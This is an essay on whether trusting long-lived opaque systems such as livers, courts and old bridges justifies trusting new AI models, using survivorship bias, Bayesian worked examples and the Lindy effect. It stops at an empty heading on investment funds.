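# Survivorship Bias Among the Opaque Systems People Trust

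## The argument that people already trust opaque systems

A system is opaque if the people who rely on it cannot follow or check its steps from input to output in useful time. People depend on their livers to break down painkillers, on wetlands to keep water clean, and on old court systems to produce tolerable results, though almost nobody can trace how these systems do it. Large AI models are also opaque, even to the engineers who build them. Some writers argue that because people already get along with many things they do not understand, one more opaque system is no cause for alarm.

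The main objection to this reasoning is that judging opaque systems in general by the ones still around may be survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole class by the members that passed a selection and leaving out those that failed. Bodies, wetlands and courts survived a long history in which many other versions failed, while a model that finished training last month has no such history. The strength of the objection depends on what "opaque" means and on what the familiar examples can prove.

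### Opaque to whom

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) gives the definition that later writers start from. A process is "epistemically opaque" relative to an agent X at a time t if, at t, X does not know some element of the process that matters for justifying its result. Which elements matter can differ from person to person, since one reader of a mathematical proof may need a certain step before accepting the theorem while another finds it trivial and skips it. Humphreys also called a process essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He put most computer simulations in this stronger category because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

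Opacity is a relation between a process and a person, so the same machine can be opaque to one person and clear to another. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, added that the relevant person is the decision-maker or responsible agent, who must be able to survey the steps in time to act on them. A reader of his post objected that he did not know how his refrigerator, his phone or an MRI machine worked either. Schliesser answered that it depends on the circumstances, since opacity is relative to the responsible agent. Another reader suggested asking instead whether the relevant experts can work out why a thing failed. Refrigerators pass this test because an owner who cannot follow the refrigerant around the circuit can call a repair engineer who can.

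Schliesser wrote that neither the users nor the engineers of a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text) can survey the steps behind an output in real time, and he doubted that they could always do so afterwards. In an earlier post, *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, he had argued that policy should consider where a given opacity comes from. He cited Jenna Burrell's well-known division of opacity into three kinds, which come from corporate secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the way machine-learning algorithms operate. More training would let a refrigerator's owner understand how it works, but it would help a language model's user much less, because even the people with the most training are in nearly the same position.

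The refrigerator is a poor example for reassuring the public about AI because experts understand how it works. Better examples are systems that even experts don't fully understand, which is why people who make this argument usually cite bodies, ecosystems and institutions.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the reassuring argument runs as follows.

1. People do not understand how bodies, ecosystems and long-lived institutions work.
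2. People rely on these systems anyway, and they are right to.
3. So opacity alone is no sign of danger.
4. So the opacity of an AI model is no reason for alarm.

Premise 1 is true enough if "understand" means being able to follow the steps. Physiologists know a lot about the body, but no physician can trace a particular patient's response to a particular meal. In premise 2, "right to" means that the systems are benign, or unlikely to do serious harm to the people who rely on them. A long-lasting system isn't necessarily benign, since a tyranny can last for generations.

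The problem is in step 3, which can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that an opaque system need not be dangerous. The premises establish this, since a single benign example, such as a healthy liver, is enough to prove it. The strong reading is that opaque systems tend to be benign, or at least that opacity does not raise the chance of harm. Step 4 needs the strong reading, because a person deciding whether to worry about a new model needs to know how opaque systems usually turn out. But the premises show only that some opaque systems are benign, which does not establish that they tend to be.

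The premises support a high value for P(benign | opaque and long trusted), the probability that a system is benign given that it is opaque and people have trusted it for a long time. Step 4 requires a high value for P(benign | opaque and new), which could be close to 0 even if the first probability were close to 1.

The weak reading is a valid reply to someone who argues that a system will hurt us because nobody understands it. That argument assumes that all opaque systems are harmful, and the human body is a counterexample. People go wrong when they treat this rebuttal as a reason to be calm about a particular system.

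*All Boxes Are Black* retells a puzzle from the machine-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in which a cancer patient must choose between an AI surgeon that cannot explain itself but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Should the law forbid the AI surgeon? Peter Wang, the chief executive of the software company Anaconda, replied that medicine is already a black box, since everyone who swallows a pill trades a likelihood of cure against a likelihood of complications. Both the puzzle and the reply seem right as far as they go, but Hinton's patient knows the cure rates, so somebody must have watched a lot of operations. Opacity matters much less once the rate is known. Doctors prescribe some drugs on the strength of trials, for example, even though nobody knows how the drugs work. Nobody yet knows the rate for a new model, and the puzzle makes this problem easy to overlook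 by supplying the cure rates.

*All Boxes Are Black* goes further than Hinton or Wang. According to the paper, fully understanding any object would require knowing how it responds to every possible interaction with its surroundings. That is impossible except in trivial cases, so all boxes are black and the phrase "black box" does more harm than good. If so, opacity could not distinguish safe things from dangerous ones, because everything would be opaque. But this conclusion depends on a very demanding standard of understanding. An engineer who can quickly find the fault in a refrigerator understands it well enough for that purpose, even without knowing everything it might do.

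### Doctors and other human experts

People who argue that we already trust opaque systems often use human experts as their example. Vijay Pande, then an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this argument about medicine in a 2018 essay for *The New York Times*. He was responding to warnings that nobody knew how the most advanced algorithms worked, and to a recommendation by the AI Now Institute at New York University that agencies responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education avoid such technology.

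Pande asked the reader to imagine a patient who wants to know how her doctor reached a diagnosis. The doctor can mention some of the data but probably cannot say which studies shaped her judgment, what she absorbed from her mentors, or how all this combined with a hunch, and she may never have been aware of some influences. Pande concluded that human intelligence has always been a black box, and that people make decisions they cannot fully explain every day, often successfully. He also argued that AI is more transparent than human intelligence, because people can audit and examine a model in ways they cannot examine a brain. He took it for granted that debugging tools would improve.

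These two claims serve different purposes, since nobody would need reassurance about AI's opacity if AI were really the more transparent. Eight years later, by Schliesser's description, engineers still could not follow a language model's steps as it worked, so the reassurance depends mostly on the comparison with the doctor. That comparison leaves out the reasons patients trust doctors. The doctor in the example went to medical school, passed examinations, worked under supervision and holds a licence that she can lose.

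Robin Berjon replied to Pande within months in *Fear the Black Box* and found two unstated assumptions in the essay. Pande had assumed that AI is opaque in the same way as human thought, and that opacity is the only thing that matters for trust. Berjon rejected both. Patients and colleagues expect a doctor to retrace her reasoning in steps that a third party could reproduce, not to list the neurons that fired, so that they can find the faulty step if she was wrong. This matters most when the conclusion is surprising. A doctor with an unexpected diagnosis has to persuade her colleagues, whereas a surprising output from a machine-learning system might be "a flash of genius or a bug", and it can be hard to know which.

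This first reply has weakened somewhat since 2018, because language models now give reasons in words too. A doctor's stated reasons may not be the ones that led to her diagnosis, but her colleagues can still check whether they support it. People can check a model's stated reasons in the same way. One reader of Schliesser's post described doing this with a model's written chain of reasoning, while granting that the chain is not guaranteed to be intelligible.

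Berjon's other reply is that medicine has a procedure for things that work for unknown reasons, the clinical trial, which he described as "a method of rendering black box decisions acceptably safe". He argued that algorithms that affect people's lives should go through trials at least as thorough as those for drugs, and that if brains and software are interchangeable as decision-makers, their safeguards should be too. On this view, trust in an opaque system must rest on evidence of how it has behaved, a requirement the reassuring argument lacks.

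In June 2026, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran made the same comparison about language models in a comment under Schliesser's post. He wrote that much of the opacity in relying on a language model is the same kind as in relying on an expert human. He thought earlier decades of computerization had made things more transparent and that language models were partly undoing that. Schliesser accepted the likeness and said it was a feature of his own argument, but he disagreed about the earlier decades. He said attempts to remove opacity with computers had generally created new kinds of it. His example was databases built for transparency that almost nobody can now maintain.

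Schliesser and Pande drew nearly opposite conclusions from the likeness. Schliesser argued that societies surround opaque experts and officials with auditors, courts, professional training and record-keeping, at great expense, rather than simply trusting them. He regarded managing this kind of ignorance as a central part of government since the eighteenth century. Aviation was his example of how people learn from failures under such arrangements. Aircraft carry flight recorders, and investigators reassemble the wreckage of a crash and reason backwards from the damage to the cause. When a language model is involved in a disaster, investigators may establish that its output contributed and still not know which instruction or internal state produced that output. Schliesser saw no equivalent of the flight recorder for these models.

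Another commenter doubted that the two kinds of opacity raise the same concerns, noting that people have "nowhere near the background familiarity with AI" that they have with humans. That remark comes close to the survivorship objection. A person meeting an unfamiliar doctor already knows a good deal about doctors and more about human beings.

### The double-standard dispute

Philosophers have also debated whether it is fair to demand more transparency from an algorithm than from a person. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that it mostly is not. They criticized, among others, a British House of Lords committee that had called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. They argued that human decision-makers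 cannot meet that standard either.

Their evidence covers several professions. A researcher they quote says that a human credit checker relies heavily on the first few seconds and on whether the applicant is well groomed. A review of psychological research on courts found that prejudicial publicity affected judges and jurors about equally. A judge who has already decided which outcome is fair may search for precedents to support it. People in general invent reasons after the fact and believe them. Psychologists whose work Young (2022) described for the British Psychological Society similarly argued that algorithms attract more suspicion because people mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide.

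Zerilli and colleagues wanted explanations from algorithms to take the same form as explanations from people. They borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. For example, someone who asks why Mary stayed home on Saturday wants to hear that she is saving for a house, not how her neurons fired. An equivalent explanation for an insurer's algorithm would list the factors that counted for and against a driver, or describe what would have changed the result, such as less driving at night. They thought the standard for explanations should rise with the stakes and be the same for people and algorithms. They allowed exceptions, though, and thought a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

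Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defended the double standard with two arguments. The first uses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft had an automatic stability system that relied heavily on one sensor. The sensor malfunctioned, and the system pushed the nose down. In the language of beliefs and desires, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct this. To prevent another crash, however, engineers need a design-level explanation, which would show that a single faulty sensor could have this effect. Engineers can also change an algorithm's design far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argued that this greater control brings greater responsibility and therefore a higher standard by default.

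The second argument concerns what they call proper black boxes. They imagine a network that uses 1,200 input features to recognize dogs in pictures. One of its deciding factors might be a formula that divides the seventh power of one pixel's value by the cube of another's and multiplies the result by two further terms. This formula doesn't correspond to any ordinary belief about dogs, so it can't be reported as the kind of reason a person would give. Software can supply an approximate reason, but nobody can verify that it is faithful to what the network computed, which leaves only design-level explanations.

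The first argument is more convincing, but it proves less about AI than it might appear to. The Boeing system followed rules that engineers had written, and investigators could find the fault. That case shows the value of transparency where people have it. A design-level explanation also exists in the dog-recognition case, but it may do little more than describe the arithmetic.

Both sides of this dispute mainly argue about what explanations people may demand. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill (2024) focused instead on the chance that an opaque decision-maker will do serious harm. He reduced the case made by Zerilli and colleagues to two premises, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. He disputed only the second, writing that "AI fails to be opaque in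 the way that humans are opaque."

Hill meant that the hidden processes behind human decisions evolved over a long time in similar environments and are much the same from one person to the next. The hidden processes of AI systems change quickly and come from very different data and goals. For example, people are racist in predictable ways, while an AI system might be racist in new ways that are also hidden in new ways. To show that he was not prejudiced against machines, Hill imagined new kinds of humans who evolved as fast as AI, in as many environments, and who might care as little about human concerns. He thought nobody should entrust decisions to them either. But if one kind of opaque AI evolved slowly, and people had observed it for a long time and could predict it as well as they predict each other, he thought the relevant difference between it and humans might disappear.

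Hill's argument is the closest published one to the survivorship objection. His main point is right: two systems can be equally opaque while people know far more about what one of them will do. This doesn't depend on his generous description of human opacity as "safe", or on his most dramatic contrast, an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which rests on predictions he leaves open. The survivorship objection adds a reason why the known cases are misleading, which is that people know and trust them partly because they survived a selection.

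### Diagoras and the missing shipwrecks

Cicero tells the oldest well-known story about this mistake in *On the Nature of the Gods*, a dialogue he wrote in 45 BC. Diagoras of Melos, a Greek poet with a reputation for atheism, was visiting Samothrace. A friend showed him paintings of people who had survived dangerous storms, as proof of how many the gods had saved in answer to prayer. Diagoras replied that he saw the ones who were saved, but "where are those painted who were shipwrecked?" Only survivors could commission paintings, so as long as some sailors got home, there would be paintings on the wall whether or not prayer had any effect.

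The list of opaque systems that people trust resembles that wall. It omits extinct species, ecosystems that collapsed and institutions that dissolved after a decade. Premise 2 of the reassuring argument is also selective. It covers only opaque systems on which people are right to rely, so a harmful system could not count as an example.

People commonly estimate how likely something is in a new case from how often it happened in earlier cases of the same sort, which are called the reference class. A sailor about to leave Samothrace who wants to know his chances should use everyone who set out on that voyage as his reference class. If he uses only those who had a painting made afterwards, he will conclude that the crossing is perfectly safe. A single case belongs to many classes, such as voyages, winter voyages and voyages in old ships, which can give very different answers, and choosing among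 them is hard. But a class that includes only people who arrived is plainly the wrong one for estimating the chance of arriving.

The reassuring argument draws its examples from opaque systems that are still in use after a long history. A newly trained model has weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from a recent training run and has had little or no use outside tests, so it belongs with opaque systems near the start of their history. If many variants of the older systems failed because they were unstable or harmful, the good behavior of the survivors is weak evidence about how a new model will behave.

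The objection could fail at each "if". Perhaps few variants ever failed, in which case the survivors represent their class fairly well. Perhaps many disappeared for reasons unrelated to harm. A new model may also have undergone something that can substitute for a long history, such as severe testing, or the record of earlier models may be evidence about it, much as the record of the human species is evidence about a newborn child. These are largely factual questions, and the answers may differ for livers, wetlands and courts.

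Even if the objection succeeds in every case, it shows only that the familiar examples do not establish that opacity is safe, not that opacity is dangerous. Cicero's next story about Diagoras illustrates the difference. During a storm at sea, the frightened crew told Diagoras that they deserved it for having taken such a man aboard. He pointed to other ships struggling in the same storm and asked whether they believed he was on board those too. The sailors had blamed him on the basis of one bad outcome and one conspicuous feature, without comparing their ship with the others.

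Showing that opacity is dangerous would require comparing how often opaque and transparent systems do harm when they are of similar age and have similar stakes. Because failures are missing from the record, that rate is unknown and may turn out to be low. Transparent systems kill people too, as the stability software on the 737 Max did, although its engineers could read every rule in it. Someone who gives up the reassuring argument may still have good reason to be careful, because even a small probability of severe harm justifies testing before use. That case for caution depends on how severe the harm could be and how little is known about the particular system.

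## What survival shows about the survivor and about its class

People draw two different conclusions from a system's survival. When a bridge has stood for three hundred years, they conclude that it is probably sturdy, meaning that it has a low risk of failing in any given year. When they see several such bridges, they conclude that bridges as a class are probably sturdy. The first conclusion can be sound, but the second leaves out the bridges that collapsed. The reassuring argument about AI depends on a conclusion about a class, because a new model has no long record of its own.

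### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 new systems start in the same year. Ten per cent are sturdy, with a 0.1% risk of failing in any year, and 90% are fragile, with a 5% risk. Nobody can tell the two sorts apart by looking, and failure is permanent. A sturdy system's chance of surviving 200 years is 0.999^200, or about 82%. A fragile system's chance is 0.95^200, or about one in 28,500. After 200 years, about 8,190 systems remain, and only three of them are fragile.

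Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer for a single old system:

P(sturdy | lasted) = P(lasted | sturdy) × P(sturdy) / P(lasted)

= (0.819 × 0.1) / (0.819 × 0.1 + 0.000035 × 0.9) ≈ 0.9996

The chance that the system is sturdy was 10% before anyone knew its age and is now over 99.9%. It rises gradually as the fragile systems fail.

| Age in years | Systems left | Share that are sturdy | Risk of failing in the next year |
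| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100,000 | 10% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 42,066 | 23% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 16,437 | 58% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 9,581 | 94% | 0.37% |
| 200 | 8,190 | 99.96% | 0.10% |

So the conclusion about the survivor is excellent here, but the one about the class is badly wrong, because a new system's first-year risk is about 44 times that of a 200-year-old system.

Studying the old systems more closely would not show how risky a newcomer is. If only 1% of the systems had been sturdy at the start, or as many as 90%, the 200-year-olds would still have a yearly risk of about 0.1%, as in the original example. But a newcomer's first-year risk would be 5% if 1% had been sturdy and 0.6% if 90% had been. The visible difference is the number of systems left, about 800 in the first case and 74,000 in the second, which is informative only if we know how many systems there were to begin with.

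### Lucky survivors

If all 100,000 systems instead have the same 2% risk of failing each year, about 1,760 will still be running after 200 years. These systems outlived 98% of their contemporaries only by luck, though people could easily write books about what they have in common and why they lasted. Each still has a 2% risk of failing in its 201st year, the same as a new system.

The one use of the lucky survivors is to estimate how often newcomers will fail. If somebody watches all 1,760 for a year, about 35 will fail, and the resulting estimate of 2% is correct for both groups. In the mixed world, about eight of the 8,190 survivors would fail in a year, and the resulting estimate of 0.1% would be far too low for newcomers.

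The reassuring argument works only if old systems are both sturdy and representative of new ones. If systems differ in risk, survival is good evidence that a system is sturdy, but it also makes the survivors a poor sample of newcomers. If all systems have the same risk, the survivors are a fair sample, but their age doesn't show that they are sturdier than the rest. Old systems can be both sturdy and representative if nearly every system was sturdy from the start. In that case most of the original systems should still be around, and checking that means counting the failures.

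How much we can learn about a class from one old system also depends on how we chose it. If we had picked a system at random when they were all new and it had run for 200 years, we would have learned something about the others, because that outcome would be unlikely if most of them were fragile. We learn much less about the class by choosing from systems that are already old, because some will survive at almost any level of risk.

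Researchers can check whether the risk falls with age if they have a full list of lifetimes. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) describes a simple way to do this for species, which works because the list includes species that have died out. If the risk is constant, a plot of the number of survivors against age is a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic. If survival follows a power law, so that the number left at age t is proportional to t^(−k), the line is straight when both axes are logarithmic. The chance of surviving the next period is then ((t + 1)/t)^(−k), which rises with age. With k = 1, it is 50% at age 1, 91% at age 10 and 99% at age 100.

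### Mixed risks

Statisticians call a population heterogeneous when its members differ in their risk of dying or breaking down. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects cases in which such differences mislead people who see only the overall rate. For example, the rate at which released prisoners reoffend falls the longer they have been out, as if each were gradually settling down. Vaupel and Yashin imagined two groups with constant rates, the incorrigible (80% of the prisoners) at 0.06 and the reformed at 0.01. The overall rate starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by year 75, although no individual's rate changes. The incorrigible reoffend sooner and leave the count, so the reformed make up a growing share of those who remain.

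Machines can produce the same illusion. Reliability engineers often see a "bathtub" curve, in which the failure rate for a batch of devices starts high, falls and stays low, then rises again as the devices wear out. The early improvement could come entirely from defective devices failing first, without any device getting better. Vaupel and Yashin warned that, for this reason, we can't infer the characteristics of an original population directly from its survivors.

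A falling failure rate can therefore mean either that the members are improving or that the weak ones are dropping out. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes the second case as an increase in the evidence that an object is robust, with no change in the object. The difference matters to anyone who is considering putting a new system into use and expecting it to become safer over time. Some systems do become more robust with use, as an institution may when it learns from its mistakes. But if the failure rate falls only because weak systems drop out, a fragile new system stays fragile until it fails. In the worked example, the systems became much safer as a group because 92% of them failed.

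### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect, which Ord studies, is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians used to discuss how long shows would run. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot stated a version of it in 1982, and the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized it in 2012. Taleb gave the example of a book that has been in print for forty years, which will probably stay in print for another forty. If it lasts ten more years, the forecast becomes another fifty.

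The exact version assumes that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, in which very long lifetimes are much more common than they would be under a constant risk. If m is the shortest possible lifetime, the probability that a lifetime T exceeds t is

P(T > t) = (m / t)^α, for t ≥ m,

where a larger α makes long lifetimes rarer. A thing that has reached age t then has an average remaining life of

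t / (α − 1), for α > 1.

At α = 2 the average remaining life equals the age, as in Taleb's example, and at α = 3 it is half the age. The risk of failure at age t is α/t per year, so it falls with age. Cook contrasted this pattern in *The Lindy effect* (2012) with people, whose risk rises with age, and with atoms, whose risk of decay never changes.

At α = 2, half of all forty-year-old books would go out of print within 17 years, but a few very durable ones would bring the average remaining life up to forty years. Some writers define the Lindy effect by the median remaining life instead, which equals the current age when α = 1, but the average is then infinite. Ord pointed out that the two definitions are incompatible, so anyone who states the effect as an exact law has to choose one.

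Ord also showed that a Lindy effect can appear when nothing is getting tougher. Suppose that each thing has a constant yearly risk k, and that k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum K. The probability that a thing lasts to age t, averaged over all the possible risks, is

(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt),

which soon becomes very close to 1/(Kt), a Pareto curve with α = 1. His example is radioactive isotopes. An atom of a given isotope is equally likely to decay tomorrow whether it is a second old or a billion years old, but in a mixture of isotopes the old atoms mostly belong to the stable kinds. So isotopes in general show the Lindy effect, while no single isotope does.

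The effect fades once the survivors are about as sturdy as their class allows. In the worked example, the lowest possible risk of failure is 0.1% a year. A system's average remaining life rises from about 118 years when it is new to about 1,000 years at age 200, then stays there. The effect also disappears if the risk rises exponentially with age, as it does in later human life.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule that uses only a thing's current age to predict how much longer it will last, giving a 95% probability that the remaining time will be between 1/39 and 39 times that age. Ord reports that Gott tried this on 44 Broadway plays, and that all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell within the range. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the range for a play that has run for a year goes from another nine days to another 39 years. *Predicting future duration from present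 age* (Caves, 2008) argues that both of the usual derivations of the rule are flawed and that nothing justifies using it indiscriminately. Ord viewed more favorably the simple guess that a thing will last as long again as it already has. He showed that over a whole set of lifetimes this guess is too high as often as it is too low, whatever the lifetimes are, but that it can be very wrong in both directions when better information about the type is available.

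### Four conditions on a filter

The Lindy effect is about how long things last, but people who rely on a system want to know whether it is benign. One sign that it may be is that it has passed a filter, meaning any process that removes failing variants, such as natural selection, bankruptcy or a clinical trial. This is good evidence if four conditions hold.

1. The variants differed in their risk of failure.
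2. Failure removed the variants that failed.
3. The failures that removed them are the ones people care about.
4. Future conditions resemble past ones.

The equal-risk example shows why variants have to differ. The filter removed 98% of the systems, but it did so at random. A high failure rate among a system's contemporaries therefore doesn't prove that the system is good.

Removal matters because a system that fails and carries on can grow old without being sturdy. Suppose that in the original example somebody restores nine out of every ten failed systems to exactly what they were and keeps no record of it. After 200 years, 43% of the systems are still running, but only 23% of these are sturdy, and an old system has a 3.9% yearly risk of failure, nearly as high as a new system's. Vaupel and Yashin gave a milder example, in which better medicine halves death rates before age 24. Death rates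 at later ages then rise because more of the frail live long enough to reach them. Even where failed systems do disappear, the record can mislead if a failure would have left nobody to write it down.

The third condition distinguishes persistence from harmlessness. If harmful and harmless variants disappear at the same rate, harmful ones will make up the same share of the survivors after 200 years as they did at the start. If doing harm helps a variant last, that share will rise. For example, if the two kinds start in equal numbers, and the yearly risk of disappearing is 1% for harmful variants and 2% for harmless ones, then 88% of the survivors after 200 years will be harmful.

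Vaupel and Yashin give an everyday example of a filter that removes the wrong things. Tomatoes at a food market keep quite well, but shoppers take the best ones first, so those left by evening tend to be the worst. An anthropologist who notices the price falling during the day wrongly supposes that tomatoes spoil quickly.

The fourth condition is there because a system's risk of 0.1% a year depends on its surroundings. When those change, the risk may change for all the survivors at once, and their combined centuries of good behavior may be evidence only about the earlier surroundings.

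### A parasite and an old bridge

The malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* has infected people for thousands of years and still kills hundreds of thousands a year, mostly young children in Africa. It has certainly passed a filter, since its strains differed in how well they spread and those that failed to reach new hosts died out. Because it still lives in human blood and mosquitoes, as it always has, its survival so far is a reason to expect it to persist. But that survival is no reason to think it harmless, because the filter removed strains for failing to spread. A patient's death reduced a strain's spread only if it came before a mosquito could pick up the parasite. This limits how deadly malaria can be, but evidently only loosely.

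A bridge meets this condition better, because the collapse that removes a bridge also kills the people on it. Medieval bridges varied, and many failed. In 1275 the weight of a procession brought down a wooden bridge at Maastricht, killing 400 people, and in 1342 a flood wrecked most of the 170-year-old stone bridge in Prague. Newbridge, in Oxfordshire, has carried a road over the Thames since the thirteenth century. It has passed a real filter, though repairs may have helped, and the main doubt is whether modern traffic resembles past traffic.

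Engineers have worked out how much a bridge's past service shows about its strength. Hall (1988), in *Reliability of Service-Proven Structures*, treated years of successful service as the same general kind of evidence as a proof load test, in which engineers put a known heavy load on a bridge to see whether it holds. De Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues (2023) remark in *Time-dependent reliability assessment of existing concrete bridges with varying knowledge levels* that every truck that crosses is a small test on this approach.

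How much survival proves depends on how severe the test was. Suppose an engineer initially thinks a bridge's strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 tonnes, which gives it a 20% chance of being able to carry a 40-tonne lorry. If the heaviest load it has carried is 10 tonnes, the chance rises to 25%. Another seven hundred years of the same traffic would leave it at 25%, because each crossing shows only that the bridge can carry 10 tonnes. If the bridge has carried 35 tonnes even once, the chance is 67%.

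This calculation assumes that the bridge stays as strong as it was. Stewart and Val (1999), in *Role of load history in reliability-based decision analysis of aging bridges*, found that accounting for past traffic significantly raised their estimates of a bridge's reliability, but they warned that decay and heavier traffic could cancel the gain.

*A review of experimental investigations and assessment methods for masonry arch bridges* (Sarhosis, De Santis and de Felice, 2016) reports that most of Europe's masonry arch bridges are well over 100 years old and carry loads many times greater than their builders had in mind. Britain alone has about 40,000 of them in daily use. A system can keep working after conditions change, as these bridges have, but its earlier record no longer settles whether it will. The bridges now have a newer record under heavier traffic, though that traffic may also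 be wearing them out. The review describes experiments in which brickwork failed under repeated loads only 50 to 60% as large as the load needed to break it at once.

*New guidance for old bridges*, from CIHT, a British body for transport professionals, describes how engineers used to assess arches by applying a load at a single point and watching how the arch failed. When researchers applied one axle load after another, as real traffic does, some arches cracked or broke in ways that the earlier work had not identified. People have built masonry arches for over 4,000 years, but for most of that time the arches carried nothing like a train of 100-tonne wagons, and engineers still do not fully understand how they behave under load.

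One sensible response is to keep traffic within limits that engineers have reason to trust. Newbridge has an 18-tonne weight limit. Cleveland Bridge in Bath, another historic bridge, has had the same limit since it reopened after repairs in 2022. Wyatt reported in *Weight limit to stay* (2026) that the local council is extending the limit for up to 18 months from November 2026. The council will also keep monitoring the bridge, which about 16,000 vehicles cross every day, so it evidently does not regard the bridge's age as sufficient proof that it is safe.

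### Survival as the ground of trust

Taleb, in a passage that Ord quotes, called a long life "an indicator of some robustness", and it often is. Someone might argue that people who trust old systems are therefore not biased, because survival is their evidence and it is odd to accuse them of looking only at survivors.

The reply is right about the old systems themselves. The right comparison for a cyclist about to cross Newbridge is other bridges that are still standing. He already knows that Newbridge has survived, so including collapsed bridges, such as the one that fell at Maastricht in 1275, would make his estimate worse. Likewise, assigning a 4.5% yearly risk to a 200-year-old system in the worked example, in order to account for the failures, would overstate its risk by a factor of 44.

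But if people are right to trust old systems because they have survived, that reason does not apply to a system that has not yet survived anything, even if it is just as opaque. Ord also quotes Taleb's explanation that his claim about technologies was "only that those technologies that were prone to aging are already dead". New technologies still include the ones prone to aging.

The reply therefore restores the conclusion about the survivor if the filter conditions hold, but it does not change the conclusion about the class.

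### New individuals of an old type

However, even a new system can have an inherited record, which is evidence about it from the history of its type. A one-day-old baby has almost no track record of its own. If its parents knew only its age, and guessed that it would live as long again as it already had, they would expect it to die the next day. In a rich country they can expect it to live for about eighty years, because they also know how long other people live.

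A newborn's inherited record is strong for two reasons. First, the process that made earlier human beings also made this one, with small variations. Its heart follows nearly the same genetic instructions as hearts that have worked for a lifetime, and it will work in much the same conditions. Second, demographers count the dead. A life table gives the chance of dying at each age for everyone born into a population, including those who died in their first week, so it avoids the survivorship bias of a book of interviews with centenarians. Ord notes that once somebody has seen such a table, drawn from millions of lives, learning that one person has reached a certain age changes the estimate very little.

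Builders also judge some parts by the records of similar ones. De Vries and colleagues describe a German guideline for load tests on concrete structures that contain many similar parts, such as the floors of a building. Engineers may test some of the parts and apply the result to the rest, but they must then use a slightly heavier test load to make up for the extra uncertainty. The increase depends on the number of parts, the number tested, and how much the strength of the critical material varies.

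A thing's type is not always clear. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a forum post that tests Lindy predictions on the wheeled huts that once took bathers to the sea, calls this an obvious difficulty: "How do you define the thing?" A new stone arch belongs to a type that is thousands of years old. An arch of the same shape in an untried material belongs to that type in its geometry but not in its resistance to frost. A type's record applies to a new case only to the extent that the new case resembles the old ones in whatever made them fail or last.

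Shared opacity is a poor reason to treat one system's track record as evidence about another. Livers and language models are both hard to understand, but different processes produced them, and they fail for different reasons. The track record of earlier language models is more plausible as evidence about a new one, though how much it shows depends on how developers made and selected the new model.

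## Whether people notice the failures that are missing

People who are reassured about AI because we already trust other opaque systems, such as livers and courts, may have already allowed for the versions of those systems that failed. Experiments give some idea of how likely that is. Psychologists have tested whether people take age as a sign of quality, and other researchers have tested whether people who see mostly successes correct for the failures they don't see. None of these experiments asked about opaque systems, so applying their results here is an extrapolation.

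### Age as a sign of quality

The University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?* describes five studies that the psychologists Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall published in 2010 on how people judge things that have supposedly existed for different lengths of time. In one study, participants compared an existing university degree requirement with a proposed one, and rated a requirement more highly the longer they believed it had been in place. In another, participants thought acupuncture was more beneficial when the description gave it a longer history.

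The psychologists recognized that the acupuncture result could reflect good reasoning, since people might suppose that a useless treatment would have died out. So they also tried a painting, a live oak and a piece of chocolate. People found the painting more pleasing and the tree more beautiful when they thought it was older. Everyone in the chocolate study tasted the same brand, but half were told it had been on the market for three years and half were told 73. Those who heard 73 rated it higher. When the researchers asked why, people mentioned taste, texture and smell, and nobody mentioned the brand's age.

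The chocolate study is the most revealing of the five. An old brand may well be better on average, but the participants were tasting the chocolate and didn't need to rely on the average. The brand's age apparently still affected their judgment without their noticing.

The effect isn't the same for everyone. *When existence is not futile* (2016) reports that people valued older objects more after a reminder of death. Blanchar and Eidelman found that some people are much more inclined than others to equate long existence with goodness (*Implications of Longevity Bias for Explaining, Evaluating, and Responding to Social Inequality*).

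For technology, the evidence is weaker. *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) suggests that people accept whatever technology already existed when they were born. In the first of its four studies, about 400 people read about aerogel, a real but little-known ultralight material. Some read that it was invented 15 years before their birth, and others 15 years after. People who thought aerogel was invented before their birth judged its effect on society more favorably, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

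Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher*, repeated this with 396 people and found a difference of only a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Her 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 0.30, so it doesn't rule out the original result. She also checked whether people simply prefer older technology. The invention date depended on each person's birth year, so older participants read that aerogel was older, but they liked it no better than younger participants did.

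Livers, wetlands and courts have been around longer than anyone alive, so a preference for old things would help explain why they are comforting examples. But the same preference should make people wary of a new AI model. To be reassured about the model, people must also make the mistake of generalizing from an unrepresentative sample, by treating the old systems as typical of opaque systems in general.

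### Successful funds and a new one

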